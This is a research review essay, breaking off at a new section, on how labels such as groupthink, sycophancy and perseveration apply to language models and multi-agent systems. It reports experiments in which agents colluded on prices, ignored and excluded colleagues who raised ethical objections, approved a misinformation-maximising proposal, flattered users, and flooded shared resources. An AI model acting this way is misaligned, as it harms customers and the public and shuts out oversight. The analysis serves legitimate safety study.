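Janis used "groupthink" for groups that value agreement over realistic appraisal, which resembles yielding and unshared evidence. Schlesinger's objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion are an example of unshared evidence, because he muted them and nobody pressed them. Homogeneity doesn't fit, because it doesn't involve members influencing each other. Even where the symptoms match, the experiments on language models don't measure the closeness between members that Janis blamed for groupthink.

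### Eighteen agents, one name

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents behaving alike. In an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

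Agents that make identical choices can use up a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they started programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Polling that often might work for an agent alone on the system, but it fails when all the others do the same.

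The agents could have acted alike without conforming to one another, although Anthropic discusses these cases as "failures from conformity". Anthropic itself explains that agents with the same model, software and context tend to act the same way. The simultaneous start in the game experiment supports this explanation, since it left the agents little time to copy each other. Repeating the experiment with no communication between the agents would be a cleaner test.

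In its pricing experiment, by contrast, the agents did influence each other. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they sent each other no messages but still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list that showed what the others were doing.

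Homogeneity also makes a group's agreement weaker evidence that its answer is right. Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions and each gets 10% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of the questions. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the other two agents use more compute without improving accuracy.

Agents that start alike can still diverge. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, the agents learned to specialise in different kinds of search. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

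### Giving up a right answer

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three small models answer questions, then read each other's reasoning and answer again over two rounds. They tried ten combinations of models and compared the majority vote before and after discussion. Discussion lowered accuracy in all ten combinations on a test of common sense, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school maths. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The largest was a fall from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, in a group with one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models.

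An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce the harmful changes.

An agent that disagrees with all the others has good reason to doubt its answer. Suppose three agents each get 75% of five-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When two agree on an answer and the third disagrees, the two are right about 91% of the time, so the third should usually give way. But if the two run on the same model, they may share a mistake, and giving way can then do harm even when each agent treats the others' agreement sensibly.

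In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 models questions, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, adding a prewritten script in which other models gave a wrong answer. The table shows how often a model switched from its right answer to the scripted wrong one.

| What the peers say | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
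|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most give a wrong answer, one the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four do so and say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four do so with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

A model was noticeably less likely to yield to its peers when it had a single ally. Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a short reason. On the two multiple-choice tests, models that knew more yielded less, but larger models were no better at resisting than smaller ones.

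Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses that the models had no reason to keep, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Faced with four wrong peers, the models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Much of this yielding may have little to do with peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small models answered questions and then saw six lines asserting a wrong answer.

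| What the models saw before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Naming ordinary people as the source did not increase the effect. This resembles text loops, but the models weren't just copying words. Six differently worded assertions worked almost as well (65.9%), while asserting a nonexistent option had little effect (15.2%).

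Hu and Qu's models had only 1.5 to 9 billion weights and were unstable. Even when all six lines gave the right answer, the models changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones. Larger models may be influenced more by who is speaking. But Hussain and Nielbo had no condition without a speaker, so their figures could include a large effect of repeated text. Before calling such a result groupthink, an evaluator should repeat the test without the group and measure how much of the effect remains.

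*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the nominal group technique, a method for human groups that requires members to produce ideas independently before they discuss them. The agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates did this and still gave up right answers.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Psychologists study unshared evidence with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that every group member has favour a wrong choice, and each member also holds a different part of the evidence for the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

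Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The river is just below the bridge to West City. A dam upstream is about to release water. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town. A massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts count against the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should choose North Hill, which also has a driveway.

People do badly at such tasks too. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

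Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile tasks about hiring, investment and buying property, running 400 episodes for each model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better of two options in about 85% of episodes, while groups on the other models did so in only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. A single coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and four agents voting by separate coin tosses would be right 31% of the time, because a tie does not count as a majority. The weakest groups scored below both of these chance rates, as one would expect if the shared facts led them to the wrong option.

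Anthropic published few details, so we can't tell from its figures whether agents kept their facts to themselves or mentioned them and then gave in. Li and colleagues tried to separate these failures using HiddenBench, their set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The researchers then changed how groups communicated on 18 of the tasks.

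| How the group communicates | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Full disclosure nearly solved the problem, so these agents could use the facts once they had them. Their main fault was agreeing before the facts came out. In ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 17.3% of these tasks correctly but 55% of all 65 tasks, so the sample or the scoring may have exaggerated the gain. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to write most of the tasks and to select those that its agents could not solve before talking. Even so, the improvement is too large for either issue to account for all of it.

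Forced disclosure works when each agent holds a handful of facts. An agent that has read thousands of pages can't repeat everything in them, and would have to guess which facts the others lack. The exchange of facts and objections is more practical, since each agent gives only one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong.

Agents can also fail to pool information without any majority to defer to. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that each had part of the information for a problem that one agent could solve with all of it. The success rates of the weakest of the 11 models fell by about half when they had to work in pairs. In the failed conversations, agents often made claims that neither had grounds for, did not ask their partner for missing facts, did not combine what they both knew, or accepted an answer without rechecking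 it. Instructions aimed at these four faults recovered a substantial part of the loss. Calling this "groupthink" would be misleading because the term implies social pressure, when the agents may simply have failed to ask each other a question.

### Why more scepticism can make things worse

Anthropic tested whether agents trust their peers too readily by having one agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned, but it could catch the liar by comparing the reports, which overlapped. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

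In this test, it would help if models distrusted a report that contradicts the others. In a hidden-profile task, the same habit would lead a group to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that making models more sceptical in general would therefore reduce one fault and worsen the other.

Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off. They defined resistance as how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity as how often it switches from a wrong answer to its peers' right one. With five different prompts that asked for an immediate answer, models gained resistance only by losing receptivity, and the trade-off was roughly the same for each. The strongest prompt from earlier research, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

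Suppose an agent using Reflection meets *a* cases in which wrong peers challenge its right answer and *b* cases in which right peers challenge its wrong one. The expected change in its number of right answers is

0.079a − 0.153b

This is positive only if *a* is more than about 1.9 times *b*. With 100 cases of each, the agent would keep about eight more right answers and miss about 15 more corrections. An experiment in which the peers are always wrong would show only the eight extra right answers.

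Reasoning step by step before answering was the only method that avoided this trade-off, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU subjects whose answers the models could work out for themselves. On hard science and factual recall, it brought the same trade-off as the other methods. Reasoning lets a model recheck a sum but doesn't help it work out a date it can't recall. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, which also suggests that a model can become better at judging whom to believe without becoming more or less trusting overall.

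Adding a dissenter has similarly mixed effects. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, accuracy on three hidden-profile tasks rose from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's groups were already sharing their facts well, and the dissenter probably disrupted this.

### Sorting 3,211 failed debates

Experiments with scripted peers isolate one process, but an ordinary debate can involve several. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Priya Pitre and colleagues at Virginia Tech ran 7,300 debates on medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Most had three, five or seven agents and lasted up to five rounds. The agents answered separately in the first round, then read each other's answers, reasons and stated confidence. If they never agreed, a moderator usually chose the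 final answer.

Of these debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy covers only the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. In most of the other 332, all the agents probably gave the same wrong answer in the first round. This selection therefore leaves homogeneity largely out of the taxonomy.

Pitre and colleagues built the categories partly from the top down and partly from the records:

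1. They chose six broad categories in advance.
2. A language model summarised what went wrong in each debate and proposed three to eight short descriptions, with evidence.
3. Software merged near-duplicates, and a model assigned the descriptions to the broad categories and suggested narrower labels, which the researchers then edited.
4. Descriptions that fitted nowhere went into clusters of similar ones, some of which became new labels.
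5. Very large labels went through the same process again to produce finer divisions.

The result has 26 detailed labels, three of which have finer divisions. A debate can have any number of labels.

| Broad category | Share of failed debates | Most common detailed label |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | Keeping a wrong framing after a correction (62.1%) |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | Premature consensus (59.6%) |
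| Coordination | 53.0% | Moderator or hierarchy failure (42.9%) |
| Use of tools or evidence | 44.5% | Failure to find the evidence or match it to the question (22.3%) |
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 43.3% | Unsupported assumption or guess (23.8%) |
| Communication | 14.2% | Contributing little or nothing (5.8%) |

Recovery failures are so common partly because the taxonomy's definition covers any debate in which the group had a chance to correct an error and didn't, which is true of nearly every long debate that ends with a wrong answer. The detailed labels are more informative. "Premature consensus" means that agents converge too early, or follow the majority without checking the answer independently. Its most common subdivision, "social convergence without verification", appeared in 1,053 debates and comes closest to groupthink in the loose sense.

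Other labels overlap with it. "Sycophancy" includes agreeing with a majority instead of evaluating a claim independently, which is almost the same behaviour, but that label appeared in only one debate. "Poor information sharing" appeared in 29. That doesn't contradict the hidden-profile results, since most of these debates gave every agent the same question without hiding decisive facts from any of them.

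To check the categories, three people read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers matched 93.4% of the errors in these descriptions to a detailed label and 98.1% to a broad category. This is good evidence that the taxonomy has few gaps, but weaker evidence that its boundaries are in the right places, because a description such as "they all just agreed" could go under several headings and the researchers did the matching themselves.

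The annotators then applied the labels themselves. On average, two annotators shared 82% of the broad categories that either of them used, and 73% of the detailed labels. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which matters because 78.6% of the failed debates had both a recovery label and a consensus label.

Off-the-shelf language models applied the taxonomy unreliably when given only the full debate and the labels. They could sometimes identify a broad category but did badly on the detailed labels, especially those that depended on whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake. The researchers' procedure, which had language models work in small steps with quoted evidence, matched the humans' agreed labels much better (0.84 out of 1 for the detailed labels).

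A judge model that read the messages also did poorly at predicting premature consensus one round ahead, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model that used only the agents' answers, changes of mind and stated confidence scored 0.75. For this failure, counting the agents that switched to the majority may be more useful than asking another model whether the group sounds too agreeable.

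### Errors in debates that succeed

A list of errors in failed debates can't show which errors matter, because the same ones may be just as common in successful debates. Pitre and colleagues therefore examined 500 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with the right answer. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them, with an average of 2.4 errors per debate.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
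|---|---|---|
| Any recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Any consensus failure | 51% | 93% |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning failure | 35% | 35% |
| Any failure with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

(The figures for failed debates differ from those in the previous table because this comparison leaves out programming tasks and adjusts for the mix of subjects.)

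Premature consensus was about three and a half times as common in failed debates as in successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of failed debates but were equally common in successful ones. An engineer who studied only the failures would miss this and might spend weeks reducing those errors.

How well the label predicts failure also depends on how often debates fail. If 48.5% fail, as in the whole set of 7,300, then 1,000 debates would include 485 failures, about 344 of them with premature consensus. About 103 of the 515 successes would also have the label, so about 77% of the labelled debates (344 of 447) would be failures. Using the failure rate for debates that went beyond one round, about 53.6%, raises the figure to 80%. In a system where only 10% of debates fail, it would drop to 28%, and most labelled debates would be successes.

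The 77% is probably too high. The model that labelled the failures was told that they were failures and instructed to explain why, whereas the successes were labelled using a different prompt that concealed the outcome. A labeller told that a group was wrong can easily call its quick agreement premature, when the same agreement on a right answer may look efficient.

A smaller test in the same paper supports this suspicion. It used 152 pairs of debates, each pair with one right and one wrong outcome on the same question, and the labeller was not told which was which. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong outcomes, so the label predicted almost nothing in this test. The test also used a different labelling model and a stricter definition, and its pairing removed any tendency for hard questions to cause both early agreement and failure.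 Relabelling all the successes and failures with one blind procedure would show how much of the original gap is real.

### What changes the failure rate

Pitre and colleagues also compared debates on the same questions that differed in one design choice. Letting agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources. Increasing a team from three agents to seven or giving agents explicit roles made no significant difference. Adding a supervisor reduced how often the group switched back and forth between answers, but not how often it failed.

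The large retrieval result shows the value of information more than of better discussion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the two are easy to confuse when a new design also gives agents more to read. For example, in the raw scores for HotpotQA, one of the two sets, teams with roles answered 67–76% of questions correctly, against 32–39% for teams with only the question. One of those roles was an "evidence reader" with access to the source text, so much of the gain may have come from the text rather than from the roles.

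Correct minorities lost more often in larger teams, in 17.7% of debates with seven agents compared with 11.4% with three. Confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since it rose by about 10 points during debates that ended with the wrong answer and by less than six during those that ended with the right one.

Yet the debates did more good than harm overall. They turned a wrong initial majority into a right final answer in 20.7% of cases, and a right one into a wrong answer in only 3.6%. Medical questions account for much of the gain. On ethical questions the debates did more harm, correcting 3.3% and making 12.3% wrong, perhaps because the agents had less evidence that could settle a disagreement. The losses that Wynn and colleagues found are therefore not typical of all debates, and an engineer would need to test a system on the kind of question it will face.

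Pitre and colleagues also report that teams running on a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but the two kinds of team answered different questions, so the researchers say in an appendix that they do not compare them.

### When agents stop emailing the objector

Simulated companies most closely resemble Janis's committees. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a consultancy in which agents with different jobs emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The ten tasks drew on conduct that US regulators had penalised, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. For comparison, a single agent using the same model received the list of roles and had to imagine the discussion.

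With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy's proposals scored 0.55 higher than the single agent's on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic had published for Claude. Single agents refused more tasks, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the consultancy's less ethical.

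In the transcripts, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues ignored the messages and then left the objectors out of later ones. Janis described something similar in people who pressure doubters and keep unwelcome information from the group. Other agents had narrow jobs, such as financial projections, and never considered the ethics of the whole plan. This second problem came from dividing up the work, since these agents had no objections to suppress.

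In a separate experiment with software teams, an agent proposed a news recommendation strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. This looks like yielding, though the reviewer may not have compared the two.

The gap depended heavily on the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, it shrank to 0.045 in the consultancy and almost disappeared in a task about treating sepsis, but stayed the same size in the news task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues do not report how often agents dropped an objector, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from excluding objectors and how much from dividing the work. Sending every email to every agent could help separate the two, because it would stop the exclusion but keep the division of work.

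*Psychopathia Machinalis*'s Contagious Misalignment Syndrome is a poor fit because no hostile instruction spread between these agents. MAST's category "ignored other agent's input" describes the unanswered emails, but not the decision to stop writing to the agent that objected.

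## Whether the labels match mechanisms inside models

A reviewing agent that approves a colleague's bad plan and a chatbot that accepts a user's wrong arithmetic both look sycophantic. The shared label would be valid by one of Kendell and Jablensky's two standards if the same distinct fault inside the model caused both failures.

To test whether a label matches a mechanism, researchers can look for an internal state shared by the cases with that label, change it and rerun the same prompts. If the label matches, the behaviour should change in all those cases, while failures with other labels should stay roughly the same. M-CARE also sorts failures by cause, but it mostly infers the cause from behaviour.

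### Reading activations and changing them

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations change with every token. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Google's small Gemma2-2B model has 26 layers, and each passes on 2,304 numbers per token.

To look for sycophancy in these numbers, researchers can collect sycophantic and ordinary answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

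w = average for sycophantic answers − average for ordinary answers

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If new sycophantic answers also lie further along w than other answers, the direction predicts the behaviour, but this is only a correlation. If the sycophantic answers in the sample happened to be longer, w might partly measure length.

An intervention changes the activations while the model is writing. In the method called steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations h at some layer:

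h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. If the behaviour changes accordingly, the direction can influence the behaviour.

Activations can predict a behavior without influencing it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which sycophancy was easy to read from activations in several parts of a model, but steering worked only in a few components of the middle layers.

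Successful steering also does not prove that researchers have found the cause of a behavior, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested directions that other researchers had derived from models playing roles, without examples of sycophancy. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, the directions for roles associated with doubt and scrutiny achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction did. The two kinds of direction were largely unrelated, so there may be several ways to make a model less sycophantic.

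### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether sycophancy is one process or several. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that answers 5 shows sycophantic agreement, and if it adds "You are brilliant", it also shows sycophantic praise. Agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. They built their main tests from questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

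In a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise had little in common with either at any layer. Steering along each direction changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

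There is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, but weaker evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are separate from each other. Before steering, the model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. If a single mechanism controlled all agreement, strengthening it could only increase sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum. Weakening it could only reduce genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement was already near its minimum. Vennemeyer and colleagues obtained both results, so a single mechanism could explain them. In favour of their view that the two are separate, the effects persisted when they removed any overlap between the directions, and they report similar separation in harder, more natural conversations.

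*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which measured agreement with opposite stances on the same issues, found much less separation with a different steering direction. On one group of opinion questions, steering against sycophancy cut agreement by 92% for one stance and 75% for the other, a desirable result if the model had been agreeing with everybody. But it also cut agreement with well-established facts by 20%, making the model less likely to affirm, for example, that the Earth is round. The steering would have looked successful on a test that contained only false claims.

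### Four failures and two kinds of unit

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, compared hallucination, social bias, refusal failure (obeying a harmful request) and sycophancy. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They grouped features that responded to similar text into 270 "parcels". A language model then described each parcel's function, such as "Contradiction Analysis", and the researchers linked the parcels to 45 broader capabilities, such as verification.

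They also divided these units by function into belief-related units, which deal with meaning, knowledge and consistency, and behavioural-control units, which inhibit or regulate what the model writes. For each failure, they measured how much each unit's activity differed between good and bad answers.

| Failure | Examples in the main analysis | Parcels with larger differences | Same pattern among capabilities? |
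|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 817 questions on misconceptions; 3,610 factual questions | Belief-related | Yes |
| Social bias | 778 questions involving disability | Belief-related | Yes |
| Refusal failure | 520 harmful requests | Behavioural-control | Weaker, not significant |
| Sycophancy | 8,500 grouped records of feedback on users' work | Behavioural-control | Weaker, not significant |

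The number of examples makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The statistical test compared two groups of units, so its sample was at most 270 parcels or 45 capabilities, and smaller after the researchers excluded units that did not clearly fit either group. The second pattern was not significant at the capability level, perhaps because there were few capabilities or because the pattern depends on how finely one divides the model.

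The activations also came from the answers. A refusal and a set of criminal instructions are very different texts, so units that respond to refusals will differ between them regardless of why the model refused. Sun and colleagues report that their detector separated the two almost perfectly, but someone reading the answers could probably do the same. Most of the analysis used Gemma2-2B, which had only been pretrained. Such a model may comply with a harmful request because it never learned to refuse, rather than because its control broke down.

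The study found that a parcel called "Country Identification" was more active in false answers to questions about popular misconceptions, by about 39 units, but more active in true answers to plain factual questions, by about 40. Sun and colleagues conclude that hallucinations on the misconception questions come from poor checking of familiar associations, and those on the factual questions from poor coordination of factual recall. This would fit the earlier evidence that hallucination has several causes. But the true and false answers may have been about different subjects. If the model knew more geography than history, a country parcel would be more active in its true answers for that reason alone. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would remove this problem.

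The researchers then intervened. For each failure, they turned up as many as three parcels that had been less active in bad answers and turned down as many as three that had been more active. This improved factual accuracy and also had the following effects in Gemma2-2B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 38.3% | 98.6% |
| Unbiased answers, average of four subjects | 58.3% | 84.5% |
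| Sycophantic answers to factual questions | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Sycophantic feedback on users' work | 59.1% | 57.3% |

Refusal failure and sycophancy are classed in the same family, but this treatment nearly eliminated refusal failure and hardly changed sycophancy. Sun and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is spread more widely through the model. They may be right, but then an engineer can infer little from the label "behavioural-control failure" about whether the treatment will work. The refusal result also needs a test with harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

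*H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons associated with hallucination and found that amplifying them made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, obey harmful instructions and flatter users. The paper interprets this as a general tendency to comply at the expense of accuracy, and traces the neurons to pretraining. If this is right, hallucination, refusal failure and sycophancy share a cause, although NeuroCogMap places hallucination in a different family from the other two.

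Both could be partly right, because failures can share one cause and still each have others. Alcohol, for example, makes people both clumsier and more talkative, but each trait also has other causes. An experiment could test this by turning down the hallucination neurons and measuring all four of NeuroCogMap's failures, along with accuracy and how often the model refuses harmless requests. If three of the failures became less frequent together, they would have a common treatment, which would be hard to see in a catalogue that lists them as separate disorders.

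Steering experiments so far support dividing sycophancy into at least praise and agreement, but they don't support a firm boundary between sycophancy and hallucination. The neuron edits in Gemma models are evidence that something inside the model contributes to repeated text, but they don't explain loops in which an agent repeats its last action because its summary left that action out. Groupthink depends on communication between agents, so no single model's activations could contain all of it. Researchers could still test one part of it by steering a model against sycophantic agreement with users and checking whether it also stops giving in to peers that are wrong.

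### Symptoms that sustain each other

Depression is harder to match to a mechanism than sycophancy because it is a syndrome of many symptoms. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Soo Yong Lee and colleagues argue that a model's reports of sadness or anxiety are not enough to show that it has anything similar. They ask for a theory of disorder that does not assume subjective experience or a body, and then for evidence from the model's internal processing.

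They chose the network theory of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, one of the paper's authors. In this theory, a disorder is a set of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, criticism may make someone feel guilty, guilt lowers their mood, low mood brings hopelessness, and hopelessness deepens the guilt. The cycle can continue long after the criticism stops. A machine could in principle have such a cycle without feeling anything.

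Lee and colleagues looked for cycles of this kind in 12 models:

1. They trained a modified sparse autoencoder to find a direction for each of 12 symptoms. Six were depressive, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six were manic, such as grandiosity and hostility.
2. They asked each model the same 30 questions about its mood, self-image and behaviour over 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model saw its previous-round answers to the other 29.
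3. For the first 25 rounds, they steered the model towards one symptom in the answers to four of the questions. They then stopped steering and watched for another 25 rounds.

Steering one symptom activated others, mainly those of the same disorder, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. Steering also affected decisions in a simulated counselling session and a resource-sharing game. A model steered towards negativity made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant ones.

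In a further test, the researchers added an instruction to respond, for example, "in a normal and neutral way". Models followed it less well when their earlier answers expressed several linked symptoms than when they expressed one symptom to a similar total degree. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but linked symptoms reduced their compliance more than they did in smaller models.

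The steering changed behaviour, so this is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but it may not reveal a disorder. Once the steering stopped, only the text of the answers carried over from one round to the next. A model that reads 29 gloomy answers and writes a gloomy thirtieth may just be continuing the text, an explanation that Schulz and Scheuber asked researchers to rule out. In the resistance test, all 12 models read answers that three of the larger models had generated, so most of them were responding to a gloomy character that another model had written.

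The instructions also encouraged this character by calling the model "capable of subjective experience" and asking it to describe that experience, although the theory was meant to work without assuming experience. Language models also wrote the sentences used to find the symptoms, so the resulting directions may reflect how such models write about depression.

Lee and colleagues reply that a model can match patterns in text and also have a disorder-like mechanism. They also argue that if models were only staying consistent, answers about a single symptom should have resisted correction more, because they are more alike than answers about several symptoms. But someone who is guilty, hopeless and low in confidence may be a more convincing character than someone who answers every question with guilt. Lee and colleagues dismiss explanations based on character mainly because they are too vague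 to test.

Researchers could test the labels by repeating the experiment with 12 traits of a harmless character, such as a sea captain who is bold, superstitious and nostalgic. If those traits also spread, persisted and resisted correction, the results would reflect how models maintain characters in general. If only the symptoms of disorders behaved this way, researchers would still need to find the same cycle in a model that had started to malfunction in ordinary use, because they induced the symptoms in the experiment.

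### Card sorting and perseveration

Tests designed for human patients can be given to a model without access to its activations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) evaluates ten models on adapted versions of three such tests: a pattern-completion test, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.

In the card test, a player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The player learns whether each choice was right but not which rule applies. In this version, the rule changes without warning after five correct choices in a row. Each completed rule earns 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, so one mistake followed by five correct choices scores 5/6, or 0.83.

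Perseveration means sticking with a response after it has stopped being right, as when a player keeps matching by shape after learning that shape is wrong. Haznitrama and colleagues count any return to a rule that feedback has already shown to be wrong, which is broader than the standard clinical measure. People with schizophrenia tend to do worse on this test, but a low score is not a diagnosis of schizophrenia in a person or a model.

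The models did better on this test than on the other two, and several scored within the range of the 11 people who took it. When the cards were shown as pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to one they had already seen fail. This resembles an agent's loop, but lost records can't be the cause, because the models saw the full history of their moves.

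A model can also fail such a test because it misreads the material or the instructions. Haznitrama and colleagues call these grounding failures and separate them from cognitive failures, in which the model lacks the ability that the test is meant to measure. In the box search, choosing a box that does not exist is a grounding failure, and reopening one that the model has just found empty is a cognitive failure. Weaker models made more grounding errors, and stronger models made more cognitive errors.

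It is not always clear whether a model has misread information or failed to use it. In one version of the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the pictures. They take this as a sign that models struggle to use information they already have, but GPT-5 may have misread the pictures. Misreading could also look like perseveration. If a model is matching by colour but mistakes a green card for a blue one, its choice may happen to match by shape, and it will seem to have gone back to the shape rule. Giving the model the same sequence of cards in words would help tell misreading from perseveration.

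The adapted tests also make different demands on people and models. People scored 0.900 on the box search without a history of their moves, and blamed their errors mainly on forgetting. They scored 0.981 when they had the history. The models always had it, so their scores are weak evidence about memory. The human comparison is narrow, since all 11 people were aged 18 to 29.

A model's score shows how well it did on the task in that format, and the pattern of errors can suggest what to investigate next. The score does not show that the model solved the task as a person would. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people also found difficult. A score from a single run may not describe the model well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy picture version of the box search, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

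A good score also doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues compared scores on the hard text version of the card test with scores on a separate test of task switching, which is supposed to need the same flexibility. The correlation was only 0.24 and not significant, although with ten models the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Changing an agent's instructions would be a better test of whether it can cope with such changes.

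## Whether the labels help the public recognise malfunction

Most people who use a chatbot have to spot malfunctions from its answers, or from watching an agent work on their files, because they cannot inspect its activations or give it a card-sorting test. A label helps them only if they know the word, understand it, notice more errors because of it, and respond sensibly to those errors.

### Who knows the word

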